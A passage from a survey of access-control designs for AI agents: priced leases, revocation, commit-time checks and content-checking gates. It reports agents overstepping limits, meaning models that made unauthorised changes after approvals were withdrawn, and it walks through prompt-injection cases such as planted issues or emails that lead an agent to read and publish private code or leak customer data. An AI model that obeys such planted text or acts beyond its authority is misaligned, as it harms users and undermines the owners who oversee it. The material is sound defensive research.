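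The prototype also rejected all 1,000 test cases for each of nine kinds of fault, such as altered requests and reused certificates. These tests show that the code follows its rules, but not whether the approval service would sign a certificate for a harmful change. He and Yu leave that judgment to the service.

On AWS, the certificate can be used only once, but the credential the broker obtains with it can be reused. The shortest lifetime AWS allows for a credential is 900 seconds, so anyone who stole one from the broker could use it within its scope for up to 15 minutes. On Kubernetes, the credentials last 60 seconds.

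The broker typically added 28 milliseconds to a change on Kubernetes and 137 on AWS. That delay hardly matters when changing one firewall rule, but a thousand AWS changes made one after another would take over two minutes longer. AWS also began to reject requests for credentials when the broker made more than about 240 a second. Single-use authority therefore suits infrequent, risky actions, while a lease is more practical for an agent that reads hundreds of files.

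### A price for holding authority: elastic least privilege

AgentCap and the broker decide whether an agent may have a permission, but neither penalizes the agent for asking for too much or keeping a permission too long. In October 2026, Parkinson and colleagues proposed elastic least privilege, in which elevated authority draws on an agent's limited budget for as long as the agent holds it. The agent sees what each option would take from the budget and can return a permission early to stop drawing on it.

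The idea of charging for access is older than AI agents. A 2004 report for the US intelligence community suggested giving staff tokens to spend on access to documents, with riskier access costing more. Later designers worried that people would find the constant decisions tiring or spend leftover tokens before they expired. An agent doesn't tire of comparing prices, but it has no natural reason to save its budget.

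Every elevation is a lease. The agent asks for a period, up to a maximum that is shorter for more powerful operations: 60 minutes for reading and 20 for writing. While it holds any elevation, its budget falls at the following rate:

ρ = s(Π) × Σ h(g) × w(g)

The sum covers every elevation the agent currently holds.

- ρ is the cost rate, in budget units per minute.
- g is one elevation, which allows one class of operation on one resource.
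- w(g) is its power: 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering.
- h(g) is a surcharge for repeated requests. It is 1 if the agent has made no earlier requests.
- Π is the session's lasting set of risky properties, such as untrusted input or sensitive data.
- s(Π) is a multiplier that rises as the session gets closer to a combination that the ceiling forbids.

The multiplier is s = 1 / (1 − φ), where φ is the share of the forbidden combination that the session already has. Under Meta's rule on three properties, a session with one property has a multiplier of 1.5, and a session with two has a multiplier of 3. A third would mean dividing by zero, but the gate refuses such a request before calculating the multiplier.

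The surcharge is h = 1 + λ Σ 2^(−a/T), where the sum covers all earlier requests, including refused ones, and a is each request's age in minutes. A new request adds λ, and that amount halves every T minutes. Parkinson and colleagues use λ = 0.25 and T = 30, so a request made half an hour ago adds 0.125. The issuer calculates h once for each elevation, at the time of the request.

The multiplier applies to every permission the agent holds. When a session acquires a second risky property, the price of its existing permissions doubles along with the price of the new one, so an agent can't save money by assembling a dangerous combination in small steps.

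The budget holds up to 600 units and refills at 5 units a minute. The issuer grants a request only if the budget could cover the new total rate for 10 minutes. Otherwise, the owner decides whether to add credit, which the agent can use only for the permissions the owner approved. If the budget reaches zero, the issuer withdraws every elevation.

Without extra credit, an agent can therefore spend at most 900 units in an hour, a full budget plus the refill. In the worked example, every session can read public issues, so the multiplier is at least 1.5 and 900 units cover at most 600 unit-minutes of elevated authority. By comparison, the coding agent with a classic GitHub token held 12,000 unit-minutes in an hour. The limit holds even if the agent ignores prices, apart from a small excess if the issuer takes time to withdraw a permission.

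### Two simulated cases

In the first case, the agent fixes a failing build in public repository A. It first requests only read access to the code, which uses 1.5 units a minute. After six minutes it has found the fault and requests write access. Writing to a public repository gives the session an outward channel, so the multiplier rises from 1.5 to 3, and the second request carries a surcharge of about 1.22. The rate becomes 3 × (1 + 1.22 × 3), or roughly 14 units a minute. Six minutes later the agent pushes the fix and releases both permissions.

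| Plan | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Read at first, write from minute 6, release both at minute 12 | (6 × 1.5) + (6 × 14) | 93 |
| Read and write from the start, release both at minute 12 | 12 × 12 | 144 |
| Read and write from the start for 20 minutes | 20 × 12 | 240 |

Parkinson and colleagues compare the first plan with the last. The middle row applies their figures to a case they don't discuss. It shows that returning the permissions early accounts for 96 of the 147 units saved, and waiting to ask for write access accounts for the other 51.

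In the second case, the agent is summarising issues in another public repository when it reads a planted instruction to collect and publish the user's private code. From minute 92 of the simulation, it asks to read one private repository every minute. The session now has both untrusted input and sensitive data, so the multiplier is 3. The surcharge rises with each request, and by the eighth repository the total rate has risen from 3.5 to 49.3 units a minute.

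At minute 96, the agent tries to open a public pull request. The gate blocks it because it would add an outward channel and complete the forbidden combination. At minute 100, the budget can't cover a ninth repository, so the owner receives a single question, which eventually covers 22 private repositories, although the task was to summarise issues. The owner doesn't answer. Just after minute 110, the budget runs out and the issuer withdraws access to all eight repositories. The agent tries another pull request at minute 125, and the gate blocks it because the session has already read private code.

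The ceiling prevented the publication, and would have done so even if access had used none of the budget. The budget limited how much private code the agent could read, but the agent still read eight repositories. The budget would do even less against an attacker who wanted only one. Reading a single private repository uses about 3.5 units a minute, which is below the refill rate of 5, so the agent could hold that access for its full hour without drawing down its budget.

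Elastic least privilege is a proposal, and nobody has tested it on a real agent. Parkinson and colleagues chose the weights and the budget to make the system's behaviour visible, and the two cases come from a short simulation with scripted requests. It is not yet known whether a model would consider how many units a request uses when it plans, though the effect of privilege labels in the ToolPrivBench rerun is mildly encouraging. A model could also leave work unfinished to save units.

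Prices also create new problems. A planted instruction could make the agent waste its budget, which would block the user's real work. A high price could reveal which repositories contain sensitive data. And because the surcharge counts every request, an agent that retries after ordinary server errors is charged more, even though retrying is reasonable. The leases, the ceiling and the budget work even if the model ignores them, so a cautious designer could adopt them now and add visible prices once someone has tested those.

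### What standards and products support

No common standard or product provides the whole procedure yet, although several provide parts of it.

| Mechanism | What it allows | What it can't express |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth step-up authentication | A service can require the user to sign in again, more recently or by a stronger method | Which extra permission the agent's task needs |
| OAuth rich authorization requests | A program can request access in detail, such as one payment with its amount and recipient | A shared vocabulary, since each service defines its own details |
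| OAuth token exchange | A program can swap a token for another, which can be narrower and name both the user and the agent | A requirement that the new token be narrower |
| MCP scope requests | A server can refuse a call and name the scopes it needs | The purpose of a call or the source of its arguments |
| AWS temporary credentials | An issuer can limit a role to one task's permissions | A lifetime under 15 minutes, and some arguments |
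| GitHub installation tokens | An issuer can limit access to named repositories and permissions for an hour | A shorter lifetime, or access to only one branch |
| Microsoft Entra dynamic permissions (preview) | An administrator can find excess permissions and ban pairs of roles | Bans on combinations of three properties |

The three OAuth extensions solve different parts of the problem. Step-up authentication helps the gate check that the real user is present, but signing in again doesn't show that the user wants this particular action. Rich authorization requests fit elevation better because a person can approve "pay €50 to this account" instead of a general payment scope, but they need a service that can interpret and enforce those details. With token exchange, an issuer can keep a broad token and give the agent's tools a narrow one. The exchange doesn't normally revoke the broad token,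 so the issuer must keep it away from the agent.

An MCP server can start an elevation mid-task by requiring another scope. But Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao note that the protocol's November 2025 authorization rules don't cover prerequisites or forbidden combinations. A designer has to add rules for both in a gate, along with a way to drop scopes, because MCP clients accumulate them.

On AWS, an issuer can give each temporary credential a policy that narrows the underlying role's permissions and a label that identifies its task. Some AWS permissions can't distinguish one firewall port from another, so He and Yu send those calls through a proxy that reads the arguments. AWS's gateway for agent tools runs under a single role that has to cover all the tools behind it, so AWS recommends limiting each tool's access separately.

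Microsoft's plans for Entra, its identity and access service, come closest to the full procedure. *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed* (Abdo, 2026) announced dynamic permissions in October. In the intended design, an agent starts with little or no authority and receives permissions for an approved task. *MS Entra Dynamic Permissions For Detecting Excessive AI Agent Access* (Nair, 2026) adds that the system can reduce or remove these permissions when the task changes or ends. *Microsoft Targets Rogue AI Agents With Dynamic Permissions, Risk Scoring* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Microsoft is also adding controls that tighten access as an agent's risk rises.

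The preview available to customers in November did much less. In *How Microsoft Entra Dynamic Permissions preview works*, Bradley (2026) found pages for detecting excess permissions and a switch for correcting them in supported applications, but many resources were unsupported or showed "Unable to check". Administrators can also list roles that nobody may hold at the same time. Each of these rules covers two roles on one resource, which is enough to stop an agent from both creating and approving an invoice. They can't express Meta's rule, which covers three properties and often involves several services.

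Microsoft offers time-limited access through a separate product, Privileged Identity Management, which companies already use for human administrators. In November, Microsoft (2026) extended it to AI agents as a preview. In December, Microsoft (2026) added a preview of temporary roles within individual applications and let any customer run its own checks when someone activates a role. An organisation could use these checks to connect its own gate. The elevation would still grant a whole role, so the organisation would have to limit arguments elsewhere.

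For the coding agent, GitHub's installation tokens already provide most of what an elevation needs. An issuer can create one that only reads repository A, then another that can write to it. Parkinson and colleagues point out that because the tokens last an hour, a shorter lease requires either the issuer to revoke the token early or a proxy between the agent and GitHub. With a proxy, the designer can end write access after 20 minutes and refuse changes to any branch except the one for the fix. The software that requests these tokens signs its requests with a private key. Because that key can be used to get tokens for every account that has installed the app, it should stay with the issuer, where neither the agent nor its tool servers can reach it.

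## Ending an elevation and checking authority at the moment of effect

Once the coding agent has fixed the build in repository A, its write access should end. Access can end when the time runs out, the agent gives the permission back, someone withdraws it, or the task is over.

| How it ends | What triggers it | What the issuer must do | What the service must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry | The clock | Put an end time in the credential | Compare that time with its own clock |
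| Early release | The agent returns the permission | Cancel the credential | Learn of the cancellation |
| Revocation | A user, administrator or monitoring system withdraws it | Confirm that this party may do so, then cancel the credential | Learn of the cancellation |
| End of task | A trusted event, such as passing tests | Know which credentials belong to the task, then cancel them | Learn of the cancellation |

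Expiry is the most dependable of these ways to end an elevation, because the service does not need to receive any message after the issuer creates the credential. But the issuer has to choose the end time before anyone knows how long the work will take.

The standard *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines an address where a program can tell the issuer that it no longer needs a token. An agent that returns a permission only reduces its own authority, so the issuer can accept the request without requiring a reason. But a careless or compromised agent may never return its token, so the issuer also needs a way to end the elevation without the agent's help.

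### Deciding that a task has ended

*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes Portico, a gate that ends coding agents' permissions when a subtask is over. In one example, an agent has to carry a timeout setting from `src/api.py` into `src/serialization.py`. It starts with access to the first file and its tests. When it asks for the second file, Portico grants access through a handle, a reference that works only for that grant. Once the tests for the change pass, Portico withdraws the handle and refuses any later attempt to use it.

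Portico runs the tests itself, so the agent can't fake the result. It also accepts a phase change reported by the software that manages the workflow, or a withdrawal by an authenticated person. If the model writes that the subtask is complete, Portico logs the statement but doesn't act on it. If the tests pass before the work is finished, the agent needs a new grant, which requires a new trusted event.

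The tests compared Portico with a system that gave agents the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. Agents completed as many tasks with Portico as with the other system. Afterwards, Portico refused all 10 attempts to reuse an old permission, while the other system allowed all 10. The refusals follow from the design, so the more useful result is that withdrawing permissions didn't reduce the number of tasks agents completed. The tasks were small, though, and someone had to write down in advance which event would end each grant.

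### How long a withdrawn permission keeps working

The revocation delay is the time between when a permission is withdrawn and when it can no longer be used. Suppose the issuer gives an agent a signed token that lasts 60 minutes, and the service checks only the signature and the expiry time. At minute 5, the user notices something wrong and withdraws the permission. The issuer records the withdrawal immediately, but the service does not check the issuer's records, so the token keeps working for another 55 minutes. An agent that makes one call every 10 seconds could make 330 more calls in that time.

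Some systems can accept a token after it has been revoked. WSO2's *Revoked Tokens*, the documentation for a gateway that sits in front of web services, explains that the gateway accepts any unexpired token with a trusted signature unless it is notified that the token has been revoked. The gateway checks other tokens with the issuer but stores the answer, so a revoked token works until the stored answer expires. *AIP* (2026), a proposed identity protocol for agents, has no revocation checks in its first version and relies on tokens that last less than an hour.

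A designer can shorten the delay in several ways.

| Method | Longest delay | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| 60-minute token, never checked with the issuer | 60 minutes (55 in the example) | None per call |
| 5-minute token that the agent must renew | 5 minutes | Twelve tokens an hour instead of one |
| Gate asks for revocations every 5 seconds | About 5 seconds | 720 requests an hour from each gate |
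| Service asks the issuer on every call | Only calls already under way | A network request on each call |

The 5-minute token is an example from *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026). He and Yu tested the 5-second method with their broker and measured an average delay of 2.6 seconds and a maximum of 5.2. An agent that makes one call every 10 seconds would get at most one more call through.

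Revocation delays are harder to control when an agent passes authority to other agents. If each agent can create a narrower token for the next without contacting the issuer, the issuer may not know which tokens exist. The OpenID Foundation paper *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes revocation down such a chain as largely unsolved. It recommends limiting the number of operations as well as the time, because a token for three calls allows at most three more calls however late the revocation arrives.

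The issuer has to enforce such limits across tokens. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) points out that using up one token doesn't stop an agent from getting a new one for the same payment. To prevent a second payment, the issuer must record the authorization itself, identified by the user, the operation, its arguments and the target.

### A revocation that arrives but has no effect

A service may continue to accept a credential after being notified that it has been revoked. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) divides revocation into six stages. The issuer records the revocation, queues a message, and gets an acknowledgement from a receiver. The receiver then stores the message, every gateway that might accept the credential starts refusing it, and finally no further effects occur. An administrator's screen might report success after the acknowledgement, with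 three stages still to go.

To test the difference, Liu and colleagues set up eight gateways behind two receivers. Both receivers acknowledged and stored the revocation, but a network rule stopped one of them from passing it to its four gateways. Those gateways received 112 of the 225 calls and allowed all of them, and each call changed a file or a database. When the network worked normally, no calls got through. The researchers had decided in advance how to divide the calls, so the 50% isn't an estimate of how often revocations fail this way.

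They then ran a live agent on ten tasks, twice each, and revoked its authority after its first call. With the same fault, the gateways allowed 344 later calls, which made 145 changes. Without the fault, the gateways refused all 31 later calls. A system should therefore report a revocation as complete only after every gateway has confirmed it, and should check the affected services for changes made in the meantime.

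### What ending an elevation can't undo

When a lease expires, the agent still has whatever it read, which is why some designs keep a record of risky properties until the session ends. Withdrawing permission to send email doesn't recall messages already sent. A change to a file may be reversible, but reversing it is a new action that needs its own permission.

Work the agent has already started may also continue. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, describe an agent that queues a job and reserves something with an outside provider. The operator then cancels the task, revokes the agent's token and sees its process stop. But the job is still in the queue, and another worker can pick it up and turn the reservation into a purchase or some other lasting effect.

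| What the operator sees | What it establishes | What may still happen |
|---|---|---|
| The service confirms a cancellation | The service accepted or attempted the request | Work already under way may finish |
| The agent's process stops | That program is no longer running | Queued jobs and helper agents may carry on |
| The issuer revokes the token | The issuer no longer accepts that token | Other credentials derived from it may still work |

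Zhu and Wang propose that every service refuse new effects that depend on the withdrawn authority and account for everything it accepted before it started refusing. In their tests, a job that the agent had already scheduled still took effect after a cancellation alone, and also when the issuer had withdrawn the authority but the service hadn't started refusing work under it. Once the service started refusing, it blocked the job. If a service can't report what it has accepted, their system records the result as indeterminate rather than assuming that the shutdown succeeded.

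Revoking too much authority can also stop work that is still permitted. A helper agent may work for two users, only one of whom has withdrawn permission. *VERA* (2026) therefore requires each revocation to specify the delegation it withdraws, so that a helper with another valid source of authority can continue.

A revocation may not end legal obligations either. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that, at common law, an organisation that has presented an agent as authorised can remain bound to an outsider who deals with the agent in good faith without knowing about the revocation. A contract can require the outsider to verify the agent's authority and define when a recorded revocation counts as notice.

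### The gap between approval and action

Revocation controls what an agent can do next, but an agent often reads an approval, prepares a request and sends it later. In the meantime, someone may withdraw the approval, or the thing it referred to may change.

For these cases, *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes commit-time authorization. An effect may take hold only if at least one complete and current justification covers exactly that effect at that moment. Each justification has up to five parts. Suppose an agent wants to change the status of support ticket 42.

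| Part | What the service checks | In the ticket example |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | A live approval covers this exact effect | Approval 3 allows the new status |
| Premises | The facts behind the approval are still true | The ticket is still at version 7, as it was when someone approved the change |
| Dependencies | Any steps that must come first have finished | The approval process is final |
| Binding | The request matches what the approval covers | The request is for ticket 42, and not ticket 99 |
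| Eligibility | The path the request took is still allowed | Nobody has cancelled the worker that sent it |

Every justification needs a grant and a binding. Whoever writes the policy decides which of the other parts a kind of effect requires.

The five parts must belong together. Suppose someone gives approval 3 when the ticket is at version 7. The ticket then changes to version 8, perhaps because a customer adds a message. Someone gives approval 4 for version 8 and later revokes it, but nobody revokes approval 3.

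| | Is the approval live? | Is it for the current version? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval 3 | Yes | No |
| Approval 4 | No | Yes |

A service that checks each part separately looks for a live approval and finds approval 3, then looks for evidence for the current version and finds approval 4. Both results are correct, so the service accepts the change, even though no live approval covers the current version of the ticket.

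If J is a justification and k is one of the required parts, the two rules differ only in the order of their conditions:

- Separate checks: for every k, there is some J that satisfies k.
- Commit-time authorization: there is some J that satisfies every k.

Each signed piece of evidence identifies the justification it belongs to, so the service can enforce the second rule by rejecting evidence that mixes justifications. If someone approves the change again at version 8 and doesn't revoke that approval, it is enough by itself, even though approval 3 is outdated.

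If a gate checks the approval and then sends the request, someone could revoke the approval while the request is on its way. The service that makes the change should therefore check the authority and make the change in one indivisible step, such as a database transaction.

This is harder when one service stores the approvals and another stores the tickets, because a ticket transaction can't keep the approval from changing while it runs. The approval service issues a reservation that works once, only for that exact effect, and expires quickly. The ticket service uses up the reservation as it makes the change. Revoking the approval doesn't cancel a reservation already issued, so a short delay remains before revocation takes full effect. Removing this delay would require reservations that the approval service can revoke or a transaction that spans both services.

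### Approvals that covered the wrong thing

Santos-Grueiro collected 17 published security advisories about flaws in three agent products, all of which the vendors have fixed. In 12, the agent did something the approval had never covered, even though nothing had changed between the approval and the action. In Cursor, a coding tool, the installation window showed a command but hid its arguments, so the user approved only part of what would run. In the other five, the facts behind the approval changed before the agent acted. OpenClaw, for example, could run a script that someone had rewritten after the user approved it.

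These cases show that both failures occur in working products, but not how often. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, and none involves a mixture of two approvals like Santos-Grueiro's constructed example above.

The vendors' fixes suggest how much commit-time authorization would catch. Fourteen of the 17 fixes check something that commit-time authorization always requires, such as whether the approval covers the full command. The other three check a fact that the policy's author would have to think to list, such as whether the contents of an approved script have changed. If the author left that out, the service would still run the changed script.

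### How agents behaved when their authority changed

Santos-Grueiro also tested whether models notice such changes. Agents carried out 18 tasks on simulated services and were told to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed a fact the approval depended on. Some agents received no signal, some received a notice, and some had a tool for checking the current status. The services did not check authority. The table shows the number of runs, out of 36 unless another total is given, in which the agent completed the task by making an unauthorised change.

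| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |

(Fable's totals are lower because Anthropic's safety filter refused some of the requests.)

A notice nearly eliminated unauthorised changes for the three strongest models. It worked less well for Qwen, partly because in 12 of its 15 failures Qwen sent the final request together with the preparation, before the notice could arrive. The status tool helped only the models that used it. GPT-5.6 checked the status after the change in 34 of 36 runs, while Sonnet did so in 12.

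The agents couldn't have detected some of the changes without a signal. But 14 of the 36 were visible through their ordinary reading tools, and the four models other than Fable still made between 8 and 13 unauthorised changes in those runs. A more careful model would presumably do better there, but it couldn't do anything about an approval withdrawn after its last check. In tests with LangChain, a widely used framework for building agents, the owner made the change after the model had requested an action but before the software carried it out, with no model turn in between. The unmodified framework carried out all 28 of these actions, and the protected version refused all 28.

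A separate coding study followed agents as they fixed two old bugs in a software library, tested the fix and published it. In some runs, the owner silently revoked permission to publish to production after the agent had read the approval. For GPT-5.6, Fable and Sonnet, a publishing service that checked only the state of the code published all 12 changes for which permission had been revoked. A service that also checked the approval at the moment of publication published none of these, and it published all 12 changes in the runs where permission had not been revoked.

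After a refusal, these agents published to a separate staging area in 11 of 12 runs and stopped in the remaining run. They had permission to publish there, and their instructions named it as the fallback. A refusal therefore need not waste the agent's work if the designer provides an authorised alternative. Qwen and Gemma rarely reached the publishing step, even in runs without a revocation, so the study provides little evidence about them.

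The code from the three stronger models passed its tests even when the publication was unauthorised. Likewise, when Santos-Grueiro revoked approvals during three customer-service tasks from an existing benchmark, the official scorer gave full marks for the unauthorised changes because it checks only whether the database ends up in the right state.

### What the method has to trust

Commit-time authorization doesn't need to trust the model, the prompt or anything the agent reads. It does need to trust several other components:

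- The services that issue approvals and report facts must be honest, and must give every justification a unique identifier.
- The policy must list every fact the approval depends on.
- Every protected effect must pass through the service that performs the check.
- That service must check and act in one indivisible step.

Under these assumptions, computer-checked proofs in the Lean language show that the service never makes a change without a valid justification. The proofs cover a mathematical model of the system, not the Python code that Santos-Grueiro tested. The second and third assumptions are the hardest to meet, because people forget to list facts and existing systems often have a second route to the same data. The method doesn't prevent an agent from leaking information it has already read, unless the service that sends information out performs the same check.

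### When the agent itself has changed

An approval can also become outdated because the agent has changed since the user approved it. The agent may have a new model, skill or instructions, or it may have saved something from a web page to a memory that lasts beyond the session. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks and found much more research on how agents accumulate and retrieve that information than on how to govern it or give it up.

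*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent with permission to diagnose a failing test. The agent later saves untrusted output from a tool as a general rule, or replaces a local test with a skill that uses the network. If the permission stays in force, the changed agent can use authority that the user gave to the earlier version.

One solution is to tie the grant to a fingerprint of the agent's exact state, so that any change to the agent ends the grant. But harmless changes would then end grants constantly. Another is to tie the grant to the agent's list of tools, but this misses changes to its memory or instructions. It also misses changes in the work itself. An agent that moves from testing code to deploying it may not have changed at all, but its next mistake could affect customers.

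Zhang and Zhang propose that each grant list the kinds of change it can survive. A grant might survive a new entry in the agent's notes but not a new model or the start of deployment. After any change not on the list, the gate suspends the grant before the next protected action, even a small one. Each grant also has a fixed maximum.

The system can activate more of the authority within that maximum when an agent performs well, but good performance can't raise the maximum, because the agent can influence much of the evidence about its performance, such as test results and records of completed tasks. Zhang and Zhang haven't yet measured how often their rule would interrupt harmless work. The rule also depends on the gate detecting each change, which is difficult when a remote tool keeps its name but behaves differently.

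*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) ties authority to current evidence about both the agent and its surroundings. For example, tests may show that a trading agent works well in calm markets. If the market becomes turbulent, those tests no longer justify the same trading limit, even though the agent hasn't changed. The system lowers the limit and raises a version number from 41 to 42. If an order approved under version 41 is still in a queue, the gate refuses it when it reaches the front. The order then needs a new approval under version 42 to go ahead.

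The version number changes only when the agent's authority changes, so most updates to the agent or its surroundings don't invalidate approvals. Shajari tested the design in one simulated trading system. The test shows that the rules work in that system, but not how well the evidence would predict an agent's behaviour. For a 20-minute lease, a simple rule may be enough, such as ending the lease if the model, tools or instructions change. The more elaborate proposals are better suited to grants that last for days.

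### The cost of checking again

The checks can be fast. Santos-Grueiro's software for choosing a justification, CommitGate, typically added 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds to the first check, compared with simpler software that makes the same decision. That figure leaves out most of the time that checking takes. The whole process, including the reservation and the final change, took about 47 to 57 milliseconds, which is far less than most agents spend waiting for the model.

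Most of the delay comes from requesting current information from other systems. He and Yu's broker added 137 milliseconds to a change on AWS. Checking whether the target had changed since the approval took 85 of those milliseconds, getting a fresh credential took 47, and verifying the signed approval took about 0.3.

Refusals of harmless actions may be a bigger problem than the delay. In the LangChain tests, each approval covered a whole ticket at a particular version. When a model grouped two approved changes to the same ticket, the first change raised the version and made the second approval outdated, so the service refused the second change. With 16 workers trying to change the same item at once, only one in 16 attempts succeeded, and a longer time limit didn't help. An approval that depends only on the relevant fields avoids many of these refusals, but whoever writes it has to know which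 fields matter.

Every extra refusal also gives people another request to review, and they refuse fewer dangerous requests as the number of prompts grows. When the facts change in a way that doesn't affect the decision, a rule should renew the approval without asking anyone.

Frequent checks also make the agent depend on the issuer. When He and Yu cut the broker off from its source of revocations, the broker refused every request once its stored information expired. That is the safer response, but it means a fault in one service can stop every agent.

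It makes sense to check the coding agent's reads against an expiry time and a revocation list that the gate updates every few seconds. A few extra reads after a revocation usually do limited harm, although an agent reading highly sensitive files may need a check on every call. Pushing the fix to the main branch triggers a release to customers, so the service should check the approval, the exact code and the state of the branch as it makes the change.

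## Checking the content of each action when permissions cannot change

Some services don't let an issuer change an agent's permissions while it runs, so leases and revocation won't work there. A volunteer who has to use a classic GitHub token, for example, can still put a gate in front of it that checks the content of each call. This is content-based authorization, which database designers were already working on in the 1970s.

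### Reading data to decide who may read it

*Specification of Content-Dependent Security Policies* (Spooner, 1983) describes policies in which access depends on the value of the data. In one example, a manager may read an employee's record only if the manager's name is in the record's MANAGER field. When an employee changes teams, someone updates that field and the next request is checked against the new value, so nobody has to issue or withdraw a permission.

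In a harder example, a personnel clerk may see the names and job titles of employees up to rank 10, but not anyone's rank, because rank reveals salary. To apply this rule, the system has to look up ranks on the clerk's behalf, even though the clerk has no right to see them.

Some early systems ignored the clerk's own rights during this lookup. Another combined the conditions, so the clerk could see a name only if the rule for reading the rank was also met. If the clerk had permission to read ranks below 5, that system would hide the names of everyone at rank 5 or above, which nobody intended. Spooner proposed a separate right called `pred`, which lets the system read an item only to evaluate a rule. A security officer can then decide for each item whether to allow this.

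Even a refusal reveals information, because a clerk who knows the rule and can't open a record learns that the employee's rank is above 10. Spooner concluded that no complete solution exists when users know the rules or can work them out. Agents have the same problem, and *Bounded Agents* (2026) assumes that an attacker can find an agent's limits by watching which actions succeed.

*Content-Dependent Access Control* (Moffett and Sloman, 1991) brought the subject to an operating-systems journal. Digital libraries later needed rules based on the meaning of text, such as allowing only adults to open documents that discuss how to operate guns. A computer can easily compare a numerical rank with 10, but deciding what a document discusses takes judgement. Gates that check agents' actions need both kinds of test.

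### The same idea for tool calls

Let P be the set of tools an agent may use, which stays fixed. A call consists of a tool t and its content x, meaning the arguments, the payload and the data the call would touch. For each tool, the gate has a test Tₜ. The calls it allows are:

A = {(t, x) : t ∈ P and Tₜ(x) is true}

The agent's permissions stay the same, but the result of each call depends on what the agent puts in it. Adding a test can remove calls from A but cannot add a tool missing from P.

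*One Policy, Four Interception Points* (2026) describes a gate that receives the tool, its arguments and target, the caller's identity and role, and counts of recent calls. One sample rule limits a search to 100 results, and another rejects queries that match a blocked pattern. The gate can also correct a call instead of refusing it, for example by removing an access key from the arguments. Rules about the caller's role or recent calls depend on context, so a working gate often checks both context and content.

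*MetaPermit* (2026) shows why an action's content matters even when the agent has chosen the right tool. In its example, a refund requires a money transfer, but an attacker gets the agent to propose a transfer to someone else, with private information in the subject line. A list of permitted tools would allow this transfer. MetaPermit uses a model to judge whether the arguments fit the user's goal, and its ordered rules then block the transfer.

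### Three pull requests

Suppose the coding agent has a token that can read its user's private repositories and open pull requests on all of the user's repositories. Its task is to fix a bug in public repository A. Nobody can narrow the token, so the gate applies two tests to every pull request:

1. The target must be repository A.
2. The text must not share any run of eight consecutive words or symbols with the user's private code.

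For the second test, the gate computes a short number, called a fingerprint, from each eight-item run in the private repositories and stores it. The gate has to read the private code to do this, much as Spooner's system had to read the rank. Afterwards it can work from the fingerprints alone.

| What the agent proposes | Is it legitimate? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A planted issue leads the agent to paste a private file into a pull request on A | No | Refused, because the text matches private code |
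| The fix includes lines from an open-source library that the user also keeps in a private repository | Yes | Refused for the same reason, although the lines are not secret |
| A planted issue leads the agent to explain a private pricing method in its own words | No | Allowed, because the target is right and no run matches |

Shorter runs would catch more of the lightly edited copies but would also block more ordinary code, since unrelated programs share many short phrases. No run length would reliably catch a plain-English explanation. The Pacman attack would have passed the first test because the agent published in the repository where it was working. A comparison with private code might well have missed the personal details.

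An agent can also leak data while using the correct tool for its task. Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Claws in Plain Sight*, gave models a customer profile and asked them to prepare a product offer. A planted memo listed the customer's age, gender, income and occupation as required information. The models included protected details in 40 of 90 calls where the prompt contained a privacy policy. With the strictest wording, they did so in 8 of 30. The tests used invented profiles and sent nothing to a real service, but they show that permission to read data doesn't determine who may receive it.

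The gate therefore needs to check the payload of every tool that passes data to someone else, including tools that don't appear to send data. Zhou and Zhang point out that an assistant preparing a report can process the records on its own machine or use a hosted service, which receives a copy of them.

### Rules about arguments: Progent

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a gate that checks every tool call against rules about the tool and its arguments. A rule might allow Slack messages only to `alice`. Rules that forbid a call take priority over rules that allow one, and the gate refuses any call that no rule covers. After refusing a call, the gate can stop the agent, ask the user or tell the agent to try something else.

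A language model writes the first rules from the user's request, before the agent has read anything an attacker could have changed. In the main example, the user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice emailed. At first the rules allow only a search for that email. The list turns out to include summarising recent emails and posting the summary to the user's Slack account. The model proposes rules for reading email and posting to Slack, and limits messages to the user's Slack name once the agent has looked it up. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outsider.

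An update to the rules is a narrowing if every call the new rules allow was already allowed by the old ones, and an expansion otherwise. A solver, a program that checks whether logical statements hold, tests this for all possible arguments to the calls. Progent applies narrowings automatically and sends expansions for approval. The planted email may fool the model that writes the rules, but the model can't add the email-sending tool without approval.

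So Progent can grant elevations as well as check content. Shi and colleagues tested the two parts separately on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o as both the agent and the rule writer.

| Setting | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| Rules fixed at the start of the task | 2.5% |
| Rules updated, with every expansion approved automatically | 1.0% |
| Rules updated, with a careful person reviewing them | 0% |

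Most of the protection came from rules that stayed fixed. Updates helped even when the system approved every expansion, presumably because they also narrowed the rules as the agent learned details such as the Slack name. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so a person would have had few to review.

Shi and colleagues report that agents completed about as many tasks with Progent as without it. AgentCap's developers found a larger drop in completed tasks when they tested Progent, so the effect may depend on the version and settings. On Agent Security Bench (ASB), a benchmark with ten kinds of agent, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

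Progent can't stop an attack that uses only actions the task requires. If the user wants a hotel and planted text leads the agent to choose the attacker's, the booking looks like a legitimate one. Shi and colleagues left two attacks of this kind out of their AgentDojo tests.

### Where a value came from: ToolFence

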